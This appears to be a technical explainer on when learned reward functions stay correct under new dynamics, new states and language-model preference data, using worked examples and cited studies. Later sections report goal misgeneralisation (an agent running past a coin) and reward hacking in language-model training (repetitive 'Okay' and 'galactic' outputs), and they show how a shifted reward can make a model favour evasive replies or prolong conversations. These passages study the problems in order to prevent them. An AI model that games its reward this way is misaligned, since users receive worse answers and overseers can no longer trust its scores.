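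The proof solves two linear equations for each action. In the robot example, let x be the reward for a successful crossing and y the reward for a crossing that loses the parcel. In the old environment, where 80% of crossings succeed, the average reward must be 10, so 0.8x + 0.2y = 10. If half succeed in the new environment, the average reward there is 0.5x + 0.5y. We can set this average to any number and still solve for x and y, because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. An average of −20 gives x = 30 and y = −70. An average of 40 gives x = −10 and y = 90, so a robot with that reward would earn more by losing the parcel than by delivering it. In the old environment, both robots would behave exactly like the original.

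Skalse and Abate prove that if S'-redistribution of the reward leaves the data unchanged, the data cannot guarantee the right optimal policies under any new dynamics. This covers the behaviour of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents. Whatever the true reward is, some pairs of rewards that fit the data have a distance arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1 under the new dynamics. This holds even if the dynamics differ in only one state, however slightly.

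An observer can also be wrong about the demonstrator's dynamics. Suppose the observer knows that losing a parcel earns −10, and infers from a Boltzmann-rational robot's behaviour that crossing is worth 10 on average. If the observer believes that crossings never fail, it will conclude that a successful crossing earns 10, when it really earns 15. With the true success rate of 80%, the inferred reward makes crossing worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 at the river and 5.4 at the depot. The observer would therefore recommend the road, which earns 6, although the robot was right to prefer the river. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the same broad class of models, an observer with the wrong dynamics has no guarantee of finding the right optimal policies in any environment, including the one where the demonstrator acted.

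A sensible learning method might favour simpler rewards over far-fetched ones such as −199 and 101. Skalse and Abate accept that such a method will probably find a reward close to the truth if the true reward is probably simple and the model of behaviour is reliable within the set of simple rewards. On the grid, a preference for simplicity does favour the plain reward. But in the robot example it favours the wrong one, since a flat 10 for every crossing is simpler than 15 for a success and −10 for a failure. Ignoring how an action turns out usually makes a reward simpler, so this preference tends to favour the wrong reward when the demonstrator cares about outcomes.

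### Rewards that depend only on the state and action

Many researchers avoid S'-redistribution by letting the reward depend only on the state and the action, not on the next state. Skalse and colleagues note that this usually doesn't restrict someone modelling a task, since they can add states that record the outcomes. But someone inferring a reward from data is assuming that the demonstrator's reward for an action doesn't depend on its outcome. That assumption fails in the robot example. Crossing is worth 10 when 80% of attempts succeed and 2.5 when half do, so no single reward for crossing is right in both environments.

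Even when the assumption holds, shaping causes ambiguity. The usual shaping term includes γΦ(s'), but a state-action reward can't depend on s'. It can only include the average γE[Φ(s')] under the old dynamics, and that average is no longer correct when the dynamics change.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses between actions a and b. In the old environment, a leads to state M and b leads to state N, and one more step from either state ends the task. The shaped reward uses a potential of 10 at M and 0 elsewhere.

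| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action a | 0 | 9 |
| Action b | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving M | 0 | −10 |
| Leaving N | 0 | 0 |
| **Return of b** | 1 | 1 |
| **Return of a** when it leads to M | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| **Return of a** when it leads to N | 0 | 9 |

The shaped reward adds 9 when the agent takes a and subtracts 10 one step later. If a leads to N instead, the agent never receives the subtraction. Action a then scores 9 and b scores 1 under the shaped reward, although b is still best under the original reward.

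Shaping written on full transitions doesn't have this problem. The 9 would then belong to the move from the start to M, not to action a, so an agent that took a and landed in N would never receive it. Skalse and Abate point out that rewards related by such shaping and positive scaling agree even if the new transition probabilities depend on the past. (Some rewards agree about policies under all dynamics without being related in this way.)

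For state-action rewards, we can calculate what an out-of-date average adds. Write E₁ for an average under the old dynamics and E₂ for one under the new. Then

γE₁[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) = (γE₂[Φ(s')] − Φ(s)) + γ(E₁[Φ(s')] − E₂[Φ(s')]).

The part in the first pair of brackets is harmless shaping in the new environment. The rest is a bonus or penalty for each action whose transition probabilities have changed. For action a, it is 0.9 × (10 − 0) = 9.

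This ambiguity is milder than the one from S'-redistribution. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the potential has only 10 free values, so it can't set the bonuses for all 40 state-action pairs independently. Bounding the potential limits the ambiguity further. Suppose γ = 0.9, |Φ| is at most 10, and the change moves at most 1% of each action's probability to other states. The bonus is then at most 0.9 × 0.01 × 20 = 0.18 per step, which adds up to at most 1.8 after discounting. Policies with the same start therefore keep their order if their values differ by more than 3.6.

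Some changes in dynamics leave the optimal actions the same for every state-action reward. Suppose that after every action in every state, the chance of landing in one particular state rises by five percentage points and the chance of landing in another falls by five. The agent's prospects change by the same amount whatever it does, so the best actions stay the same. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (Batra, 2026) shows that two sets of dynamics have the same optimal actions for every state-action reward exactly when a single invertible matrix L, with rows that sum to 1, converts every policy's vector of state values under the old dynamics into its vector under the new ones. With 10 states, 4 actions and no impossible transitions, the dynamics can vary in 360 independent directions, and locally the changes that preserve optimal actions for every such reward account for 90 of them.

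Rewards that depend on the next state are far more sensitive to changes in the dynamics. Batra proves that if a state has at least two actions, any change to its transition probabilities alters the optimal actions for some reward of this kind.

### Evidence from several environments

When two rewards lead to different behaviour in a new environment, an observer can use that behaviour to tell them apart. Skalse and colleagues credit Amin and colleagues (2017) with noticing that behaviour from several tasks leaves less ambiguity about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that, for maximum-entropy agents with state-action rewards, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant.

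Two environments can be enough because together they provide more constraints than the reward has unknowns. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The agent's behaviour in one environment gives three independent probabilities per state, or 30 numbers, which leaves one unknown potential for each state. A second environment gives another 30 numbers that depend on the same 40 reward values.

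For the observer to make use of them, the two environments have to disagree about shaping. Suppose one environment has discount factor γ₁ and averages E₁, and the other has γ₂ and E₂. A second reward fits the behaviour in both if there are potentials Φ and Ψ such that

γ₁E₁[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) = γ₂E₂[Ψ(s')] − Ψ(s)

for every state and action. Constant potentials always solve this equation, which is why a constant always remains unknown. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if there is any other solution, the observer can't identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the name "value-distinguishing" for the condition that Cao and colleagues place on the two environments to rule this out.

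The choice between a and b shows how a second environment helps distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. In the old environment, a softmax agent with β = 1 chooses b 73% of the time under both rewards. Once a leads to N, the agent still chooses b 73% of the time under the original reward, but 0.03% of the time under the shaped one.

A second environment that differs from the first only by a harmless change of dynamics removes none of the ambiguity, because setting Ψ = LΦ solves the equation for every potential Φ.

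Different discount factors aren't always enough to tell rewards apart either. In the detour example, where the direct route earns 1 and the detour nothing, behaviour at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.8 rules out a hidden potential at the middle state, but it can't rule out an extra reward of 5 for every action at the start. The agent receives this bonus once whichever route it takes, so it doesn't affect the choice. If the middle state led back to the start instead, an agent with the bonus would go round in circles and collect 5 on every second step, for a return of about 26 at γ = 0.9, compared with 6 for going directly. Without the bonus, going directly would still be best.

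For tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward that doesn't change over time, Cao and colleagues also give conditions under which behaviour in a single environment identifies the reward. On the last step an agent has no future to consider, so its choices reveal the immediate rewards. If the choice between a and b came on the last step, an agent with the shaped reward would choose the action that gives the extra 9, because no later step would subtract it.

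These results depend on the reward being a function of the state and action that is the same in every environment. A reward that also depends on the next state takes far more evidence to identify. With 10 states and 4 actions, such a reward has 400 values. Shaping makes 10 of them unobservable in any environment with the same discount factor. Each environment supplies only 30, so an observer needs at least 13 environments to find the other 390.

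### Rewards that depend only on the state

Before these results, researchers had tried to make rewards transferable by restricting them further. In 2017, Fu, Luo and Levine introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a classifier to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the learner's. The method splits the classifier's score into a shaping term and a reward that depends only on the state, and keeps the reward. They tested the learned rewards after changing the dynamics, by moving a wall in a maze and by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Agents could relearn the task from the state-only rewards, but not from rewards that also depended on the action.

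The advance of 9 suggests why. It belongs to action a and not to b, so a state-only reward can't include it. More generally, averaged shaping tends to differ between actions that lead to different places, and a state-only reward can't represent that difference. Cao and colleagues later generalised the conditions under which behaviour in one environment identifies a state-only reward. State-only rewards are also less sensitive to changes in the dynamics. Batra proves that every change that is harmless for all state-action rewards is also harmless for all state-only rewards, and that some changes are harmless for all state-only rewards but not for all state-action rewards.

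Restricting the reward to states causes errors if the demonstrator cares about actions for their own sake. Suppose the original reward in the example is the true one, so the demonstrator likes taking b and is indifferent between M and N. A state-only reward can account for the preference for b only through where b leads, so the method would infer a reward of about 1.11 for being in N. If a and b then swap destinations, the learned reward favours a, but the demonstrator would still choose b.

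More recent experiments suggest that making a learned reward state-only is not enough. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, an agent on a windy 5 × 5 grid is drawn to a home square and a water square, with strengths that change over time. Several methods learned its reward from its exact policy on an open grid. The researchers then computed the best policy for each learned reward on two new grids, one with walls and one with "sticky" squares, where every action fails to move the agent 80% of the time. The table shows how well each policy predicts an agent that pursues the true reward on the same grid, measured by log-likelihood (closer to zero is better).

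| Policy | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Best policy for a learned reward with few features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Policy from the open grid, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Best policy for a learned state-only reward, constant over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Best policy for a learned state-only reward, varying over time | −1.355 | −1.278 |

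In three of the four tests of a state-only method, learning a reward and optimising it again gave a worse prediction than copying the old behaviour. The most successful method looks for rewards built from as few features as possible, without requiring them to be state-only. The true reward fit this assumption, since it used only two features, so the experiment shows how well the method can do when its assumption is right and gives less evidence about how it would do otherwise.

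### Predictions that hold for every compatible reward

In models of dynamic discrete choice, random shocks play the same role as the softmax agent's noise. Economists use these models to predict how people would respond to changes such as a new tax. Predictions about changed conditions are called counterfactuals. Cao and colleagues connect this use to Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so patterns in past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy.

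One response is to fix the reward of one action in every state. This normalisation is behind Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 result, which Kang calls the classical identification result. But some counterfactuals don't need a normalisation, because every reward that fits the data gives the same answer. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues worked out which counterfactuals have this property for a wide range of changes to payoffs, choices and dynamics.

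van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give a simple way to compute such answers. They use the logarithm of the agent's own choice probabilities as a reward. If the temperature is 1, this log-policy reward differs from the true state-action reward only by averaged shaping. It therefore gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same.

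The delivery robot shows what the log-policy reward can and can't predict. At the depot, going to the river is worth 9 and taking the road is worth 6, so a softmax robot with β = 1 takes the road about 5% of the time. The log-probabilities are −0.049 for the river and −3.049 for the road. At the river, the log-probabilities are almost exactly 0 for crossing and −20 for dumping the parcel.

Suppose the authorities ban crossings, so that a robot at the river can only dump its parcel. Under the log-policy reward, going to the river is then worth −0.049 − 0.9 × 20 = −18.049, which is 15 less than taking the road. The difference is the same under the delivery reward, where the road is worth 6 and the river −9. From either reward, we can correctly predict that the robot will take the road.

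Now suppose that crossings are still legal, but the path to the river has washed away and leads to a dead end where the robot earns nothing more. The delivery reward gives 0 for taking the path and 6 for the road, so the robot should take the road. The log-policy reward still gives −0.049 for the path and −3.049 for the road, so someone using it would predict that the robot will take the path. The log-policy reward counts the whole benefit of going to the river as a reward for setting off. Cao and colleagues find a similar assumption in many maximum-entropy methods, which in effect treat the demonstrator as short-sighted.

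The table lists which predictions are the same for every state-action reward that fits a softmax agent's behaviour, when the observer knows the temperature.

| Change | Same prediction for every compatible reward? |
|---|---|
| Banning some actions | Yes |
| Adding a known amount to some rewards | Yes |
| Multiplying some rewards by a known factor | Not in general |
| Changing where actions lead | Not in general |
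| Changing the discount factor | Not in general |

Adding a fixed amount is safe because two rewards that differ by shaping still differ by the same shaping afterwards, but multiplying can break the equivalence. In the choice between a and b, halving the reward for leaving M has no effect under the original reward, because that reward is 0. Under the shaped reward, it changes the reward for leaving M from −10 to −5, so a is worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 and beats b. Even when the change is a fixed amount, the observer must know the scale of the reward. A subsidy of €100, for example, is a known addition only if the observer knows how much €100 is worth to the agent compared with the noise in its choices.

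For the other changes, the observer needs information that behaviour in one environment can't provide. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest using domain knowledge, such as a good reason to think that an outside option has no immediate reward, or a separate dataset of directly recorded rewards. They also derive confidence intervals for many quantities, including the value that an agent pursuing the log-policy reward would achieve under new dynamics. More data will narrow that interval. But unless the true reward meets a known normalisation, the interval still describes an agent with the log-policy reward, which would behave differently from the observed robot on the washed-out path.

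## Different extensions to states never met before

A new state brings transitions that have no reward, so someone has to extend the reward function before it can guide any choice there. Changing the discount factor or the dynamics doesn't require this, because it changes how much each transition counts, and every transition already has a reward.

Suppose a new bridge lets the delivery robot deliver across the river directly from the depot. Perhaps the designer set the reward for a successful crossing at 15 because the customer on the far bank is especially important, in which case a delivery over the bridge should also earn 15. Or perhaps the 15 includes a premium for a difficult route, and an easy delivery over the bridge should earn 6, like one by road. Going to the river and crossing has a value of 9, so the robot uses the bridge under the first extension but not under the second. Both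 extensions agree with the delivery reward on every old transition.

No equivalence between rewards on the old transitions can determine the rewards in new states. Even two designers who assigned identical rewards to the old transitions could extend them differently.

### States the agent can't reach

The same freedom exists within a fixed model if the agent can't reach some of its states. Skalse and colleagues prove that the observed behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy agent doesn't constrain the reward of an unreachable transition. Knowing the exact return of every trajectory the agent can follow from the start, or the agent's preferences over all lotteries between those trajectories, wouldn't constrain it either, because none of those trajectories includes an unreachable transition. If the robot's model contains a locked warehouse, a reward of 1,000 for entering it fits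 the data as well as −1,000, but the two rewards lead to different behaviour as soon as someone unlocks the door.

An optimal agent's behavior leaves even more of the reward function undetermined, because the agent also avoids states it could reach. Suppose the road runs through a town, with a reward of −1,000 for entering the town and 1,000 for delivering the parcel from there. At γ = 0.9, taking the road returns −1,000 + 900 = −100, so the robot still prefers the river and an observer never sees it in the town. But a robot that started in the town would collect 1,000. Rewards in such unvisited states can vary widely, as long as the penalty for entering is large enough to keep an optimal agent out.

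Skalse and colleagues conclude that no guarantee is possible if the reachable states of the new environment are very different from those of the old one. In that case, the learned reward depends mostly on the learning method's inductive bias, which is its built-in tendency to select some rewards over others that fit the data equally well.

### What one environment leaves open

A common bias is to assume that a state's reward is a weighted sum of its features. Once the weights are known, any new state with familiar features gets a reward. But Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that a single environment can leave some of the weights undetermined, even with unlimited feedback.

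The return of a trajectory is the weighted sum of its feature counts, with later steps discounted. When a person demonstrates a route, compares two routes, corrects one or presses an emergency stop, the learner finds out which of two trajectories has the higher return. That depends only on the difference between their feature counts. If all available trajectories have the same count for a feature, feedback provides no evidence about its weight.

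In a garden of white and grey squares, every route starts through the same grey gateway and then crosses only white squares. Each route has a grey count of 1, so the routes never differ in grey count. A robot with a weight of −1 for white and −5 for grey therefore ranks them in the same order as a robot with −1 for both. In a second garden, the robot can reach its goal over one grey square or over three white ones. At γ = 0.9, the white route returns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 for both robots, while the grey route returns −5 for the first and −1 for the second. The first robot therefore takes the white route, and the second takes the grey one.

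The proof generalises this example. If the second environment has a difference in feature counts that no combination of differences from the first can produce, then some direction in weight space is perpendicular to every difference in the first environment but not to this new one. Shifting the true weights in that direction changes no comparison in the first environment, but a large enough shift reverses one in the second. In the gardens, this direction is the grey weight, and raising it from −5 by more than 2.29 reverses the choice of route.

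To see how much the layout matters, Larian and colleagues sampled 200 grids of 2 × 3 squares, with two kinds of square and a randomly placed end point. Some layouts narrowed the possible weights to a thin wedge. Others, typically those with more grey squares, left a much larger region. These regions come from optimal demonstrations alone, so they partly reflect the limits of demonstrations as feedback. Given unlimited data, comparisons usually leave less ambiguity than demonstrations because they also rank the inferior routes. With only a few queries, demonstrations leave less. In one test layout, they left the smallest region at every budget from 1 to 20 queries.

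The ambiguity can also be one-sided. In one pair of layouts, all the weights that fit optimal behaviour in the first also fit optimal behaviour in the second, but not vice versa. A teacher who used only the first layout would therefore produce a reward that works in both.

Larian and colleagues turned this into a teaching method that picks environments whose constraints complement each other. They tested it on 50 grid worlds and 50 layouts with lava, holding back 10 of each. On the held-back layouts, the learned rewards caused no loss of return in the grid worlds and almost none in the lava layouts. Spreading the same number of queries at random led to larger losses. With demonstrations, the method needed on average 4.3 of the grid worlds and 5.5 of the lava layouts. With emergency stops, which constrain only the features along a single trajectory, it needed 5.8 and 12.

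The results are encouraging for new arrangements of familiar things. But the teacher knew the true weights, and every layout used the same features. A red square in a third garden would need a weight that was not tested in the first two.

### When the agent's description becomes finer

New states can also appear when the world stays the same but the agent learns to make finer distinctions. For example, the gamble pays 2 either way under the steady reward, and 14 or −10 under the volatile one. If the agent learns to tell in advance which way the gamble will fall, the start state splits in two. Each new state has probability 1/2, so the odds are unchanged, but the agent now knows which one it is in.

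| | Steady reward | Volatile reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action, in either half | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble, when it will fall well | 2 | 14 |
| Gamble, when it will fall badly | 2 | −10 |
| **Policy value:** always gamble | 2 | 2 |
| **Policy value:** gamble only when it will fall well | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Before the split, every policy had the same value under both rewards. Afterwards, an agent with the steady reward still always gambles, while an agent with the volatile reward gambles in one half and plays safe in the other. S'-redistribution preserves only averages over outcomes, and an agent that knows the outcome has nothing to average over. One could also measure the difference by how much return each agent would give up to learn the gamble's outcome in advance, which is as much as 5.5 for the agent with the volatile reward and nothing for the agent with the steady one.

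Potential shaping survives the split. Let m be the map that takes each new state z to the old state m(z) that it refines, and give each new transition the reward of its old counterpart:

R̃(z, a, z') = R(m(z), a, m(z')).

If R₂ differs from R₁ by the shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then the carried-over rewards differ by

R̃₂(z, a, z') − R̃₁(z, a, z') = γΦ(m(z')) − Φ(m(z)).

This is again potential shaping, with the potential Φ(m(z)) at each new state. The potentials cancel as usual, so the two rewards rank all policies alike under any dynamics on the new states, as long as γ is the same. Positive scaling carries over too. For example, a potential of 3 at the old start state becomes a potential of 3 at both halves and lowers the return of every option in the table by 3.

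The derivation requires shaping terms that depend on the actual next state. With state-action rewards, the split makes the averaged shaping term out of date, as a change in dynamics does. The derivation also requires both rewards to be extended with the same map. If two designers extend their rewards separately, the extended rewards may differ by more than shaping.

The idea of carrying values over with a map goes back at least to de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontology is an agent's model of what exists, and a crisis occurs when the agent replaces the model in which its goal was defined. For instance, an agent might define a temperature goal by the movement of atoms, then adopt a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc proposes mapping the new states to the old ones and giving each new state the utility of its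 old counterpart. An algorithm chooses this map, which can be probabilistic, together with a map in the other direction, so that each model can predict the other's transitions and observations as accurately as possible.

In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that it has five. The algorithm maps the ends to the ends, and maps the new middle square to each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope. But the example is favourable because the agent can see when it is at an end. If the goal had been the second square from the left, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5.

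Shaping terms also keep their form under probabilistic maps. If we average the old rewards over the old states that z and z' might correspond to, the shaping term becomes γΨ(z') − Ψ(z), where Ψ(z) is the average potential of the old states that z might correspond to. But the average can include transitions that were impossible before. In the corridor, a step right from the new second square to the middle square corresponds half the time to a step right from the old second square that leaves the agent in place. That never happens in the old model, so an observer of the old behaviour would know nothing about its reward.

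De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies. The method also involves a substantive choice about value. If the state "delivered" splits into "delivered intact" and "delivered crushed", the map gives both the same reward. The designer may have given them a single reward only because the old model had one state for both. The algorithm can't take this into account, because it builds the map from the structure of the two models and would produce the same map whatever the agent valued.

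### Rewards for single answers and for conversations

Developers of language models usually fit a reward model r(x, y) to people's choices between two answers y to the same prompt x. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the reward leaves that probability unchanged. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call such rewards equivalent. They prove that these rewards lead to the same optimal policy when the model gives one answer per prompt and is trained with the usual objective, which penalizes moving too far from the original model. Adding f(x) doesn't change the optimal policy because the language model has no influence on which prompt it receives.

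*Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) models a conversation as an MDP whose state is the history so far, so each reply affects the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for help. A helpful reply earns 2, and the user says thank you. An evasive reply earns 1, and the user asks again. The best second reply earns 1 in either case. At γ = 0.9, being helpful first is worth 2.9 and being evasive first is worth 1.9. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply to the repeated question doesn't change how the rewards of replies to the same message compare, but it raises the value of being evasive first to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is more than the 2.9 for being helpful.

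The prompt term is one half of a shaping term. With the potential Φ = −f, it can be written as

f(x) = [γΦ(x') − Φ(x)] + γf(x'),

where x' is the next prompt. The part in brackets is harmless, and the rest is a bonus for steering the conversation towards prompts with a high f. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, derive the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal in a multi-step task with the same kind of penalty. The free term there includes both halves.

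The same problem affects methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method of Rafailov and colleagues relies on a normalising term that depends on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that in a task with several turns this term depends on the current state, so it no longer cancels when two trajectories pass through different states. They change the penalty so that the term is the same in every state, and correct for differences in length between trajectories.

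Another remedy is to change what people compare. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) compares whole trajectories that start from the same prompt, so the term for the opening prompt cancels. In the example, someone who judged the two conversations as wholes would prefer the helpful one, which rules out the extra 5. People could also compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to avoid this and argues that it can improve data quality. Such comparisons would also reveal the differences in f between prompts, leaving only a constant unknown.

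Even adding a constant to every reward can matter if the model influences how long the conversation lasts. Adding 5 to the reward of every reply raises the return by 9.5 for a two-reply conversation and by about 13.6 for a three-reply one, so the model gains by keeping the user talking. Fixing the absolute level of reward requires another kind of question. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds judgements of whether a single answer exceeds a given standard. With two such standards, the data determine the reward completely within its model of noisy preferences. Kim and colleagues mention conventions that serve a similar purpose, such as giving "I don't know" a reward of zero, but note that these bring in a criterion from outside the data.

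Jiang and colleagues avoid the problem differently. They learn to predict a conversation's outcome from each candidate reply, then train the language model to choose replies with good predicted outcomes. A prediction error that depends only on the conversation so far would do no harm, because the training step compares only replies to the same conversation.

### Goals that agree in training and diverge later

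In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives the best-known example, an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. The training reward was correct, but the training levels never distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end.

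Learned rewards can fail in the same way. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues (2023) fitted rewards to preferences in simulated robot tasks. Some of these rewards predicted held-out preferences accurately but led to poor behaviour when an agent optimised them, because they relied on features that merely correlated with good behaviour. Held-out data from the same source can't reveal this error, since the features correlate with good behaviour there too.

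Work with language models shows how far optimisation can move a model from the data behind its reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward models were based on the preferences of clinical psychologists and short-story readers.

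| | Counselling benchmark | Writing benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only, best point in training | 3.69 | 58.9 |
| Reward model only, end of training | 3.37 | 54.8 |
| With penalties, end of training | 3.80 | 60.5 |

When only the reward model was used, its score kept rising while performance on the outside benchmarks eventually fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit is a fault in a single answer, but a reward that scores answers one at a time does not account for how similar they are to each other.

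The results in the last row come from training in which a second language model examined samples every five steps and wrote penalties for suspicious patterns. In effect, it kept extending the reward as training reached new kinds of answer. Retraining the reward model on the patterns the second model had found did not prevent new ones from appearing. Benchmark scores are only estimates of quality, but they fell in both tasks, and the repetition is visible without them.

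*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Sadek et al., 2025) examines the choice of training levels. If the coin is rarely away from the end, an agent that ignores it loses little on average, so ordinary training may not correct the mistake. The paper proves that successfully minimising the largest loss on any level prevents this mistake. In its grid-world experiments, methods based on this idea were more robust than ordinary training, but they did not always find the intended policy.

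### Does simplicity pick the right extension?

A preference for simple rewards might still lead the learner to the right extension. The learner needs some preference among extensions because the old data don't distinguish between them, and preferring simplicity works well when the true reward is simple in the learner's terms, as it was on the windy grid.

But choosing the simplest reward often means assuming that whatever made no difference before doesn't matter. In the first garden, the grey weight could be anything, and the simplest value is 0. A robot with that weight takes the grey route in the second garden and loses 2.29 by the true reward. In the lava layouts of Larian and colleagues, the true weight for standing on lava is −8. A layout without lava provides no evidence about this weight, so a learner that prefers small weights would set it to 0 and treat lava as safe.

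Simplicity also favours the steady reward over the volatile one, as it favours a flat reward for every river crossing. If the volatile reward is the true one, an agent that learned the steady reward averages 2 after the split, when it could have averaged 7.5.

In other cases, simplicity doesn't favour either extension. "Reach the end of the level" is no more complicated than "reach the coin", and it may be easier to learn for a network that takes the screen as input. For the bridge, "15 for deliveries to the far bank" and "15 for difficult deliveries" are about equally short. Which is simpler depends on whether the learner already has a feature for places or one for difficulty, and the simpler one need not be the one the designer prefers.

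An agent can also act without settling on one extension. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust way of using rewards when several non-equivalent ones may fit the data. One rule of this kind minimises the largest possible loss. If the grey weight lies somewhere between −5 and −1, the white route loses at most 1.71 compared with the better choice, and the grey route at most 2.29, so the robot takes the white route. If the weight could be as high as 0, the white route could lose up to 2.71, so the robot takes the grey one. The choice depends on which weights the designer considers possible, and behaviour in the first garden provides no evidence about the grey weight.

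## Stricter equivalences and reward distances: what each still treats as the same

Optimal-policy equivalence misses every difference described so far, and policy-order equivalence misses most of them. An obvious remedy is to require equivalent reward functions to agree on more than policies.

Two rewards are trajectory-lottery equivalent at a given discount factor if they give the same ranking, by expected return, of all probability distributions over trajectories from the same start state. These include distributions that no policy could produce, such as one in which the gamble is certain to win. The steady and volatile rewards are therefore not trajectory-lottery equivalent, although they rank all policies the same way.

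If all conceivable trajectories count, two rewards are trajectory-lottery equivalent exactly when they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling. (Skalse and colleagues proved the corresponding result for trajectories that the agent can follow.) By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, rewards that agree about all lotteries from a state s have returns related by G₂ = kG₁ + b(s), with k > 0. The constant b can vary with the start state, because no lottery mixes trajectories from different start states. A trajectory from s consists of one transition to s' and then a trajectory from s', so the return from s is R(s, a, s') plus γ times the return from s'. Applying the relation at both s and s' gives

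R₂(s, a, s') = kR₁(s, a, s') + b(s) − γb(s').

The last two terms are potential shaping with the potential −b.

### Agreement about policies under every dynamics

One might expect two rewards that rank all policies alike under every dynamics to be trajectory-lottery equivalent. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give a counterexample. Suppose a gardener can plant bulbs from a mixed bag, and each bulb flowers red or white. One reward function gives 1 for red and 0.5 for white, another gives 0.5 for red and 1 for white, and both give 0 for everything else. (The original proof has a small positive number in place of 0.5.)

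A policy's value is the discounted expected number of plantings multiplied by the average reward of a planting. If 30% of the bulbs flower red, that average is 0.65 under one reward and 0.85 under the other. Other dynamics change the averages, but both stay positive as long as some bulbs flower, so the policy that plants more is better under both rewards. If no bulb ever flowers, all policies tie under both.

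Yet the two rewards rank the colours differently. No policy can show this difference, because planting is the only action that earns reward and the gardener doesn't control the colour. A choice between a guaranteed red flower and a guaranteed white one would reveal it.

### Agreement at every discount factor

Trajectory-lottery equivalence applies at one discount factor, so it still doesn't separate the detour reward from its shaped version at γ = 0.9. Suppose we require it at every discount factor between 0 and 1. Assume that there are no terminal states and that conceivable trajectories include every transition, possible or not. Then for each γ there are a scale k_γ and a potential Φ_γ with

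R₂(s, a, s') = k_γ R₁(s, a, s') + γΦ_γ(s') − Φ_γ(s).

Writing the same equation for another discount factor δ and subtracting gives

(k_γ − k_δ) R₁(s, a, s') = [δΦ_δ(s') − γΦ_γ(s')] + [Φ_γ(s) − Φ_δ(s)].

The right-hand side is a function of s' plus a function of s, so unless R₁ also has the form h(s) + g(s'), the two scales must be equal and the right-hand side must be zero. One bracket depends only on s' and the other only on s, so both must be constant, which gives Φ_γ − Φ_δ = c and γΦ_γ − δΦ_δ = c for some number c. Combining these gives (γ − δ)Φ_δ = (1 − γ)c, so the potential is the same in every state. Shaping with a constant potential adds the same amount to every reward. Agreement at two discount factors therefore means the rewards can differ only by positive scaling and a constant shift.

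Terminal states rule out the constant shift too, because their potential has to be zero.

Rewards of the form h(s) + g(s') can be an exception. Suppose one reward function gives an agent 3 each time it arrives at a museum, and another gives it 3 when it departs, one step later. Apart from a fixed extra reward if the agent starts in the museum, moving the reward to departure multiplies every return by the discount factor γ. Because γ is positive, the two reward functions rank all lotteries from the same start alike at every discount factor, even though no single scale and shift turns one into the other. For rewards that depend only on the current state, the only other change allowed besides scaling and shifting is to split the reward between arrival and departure in this way.

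The table shows how many of the 400 directions each equivalence leaves open in the environment with 10 states and 4 actions. All four also allow positive scaling.

| Two rewards must agree about | Independent directions in which they can differ |
|---|---|
| The optimal policies | All 400, for small changes, if each state has one best action |
| The order of all policies | 370 |
| All trajectory lotteries at one discount factor | 10 |
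| All trajectory lotteries at every discount factor | 1, apart from the exception above |

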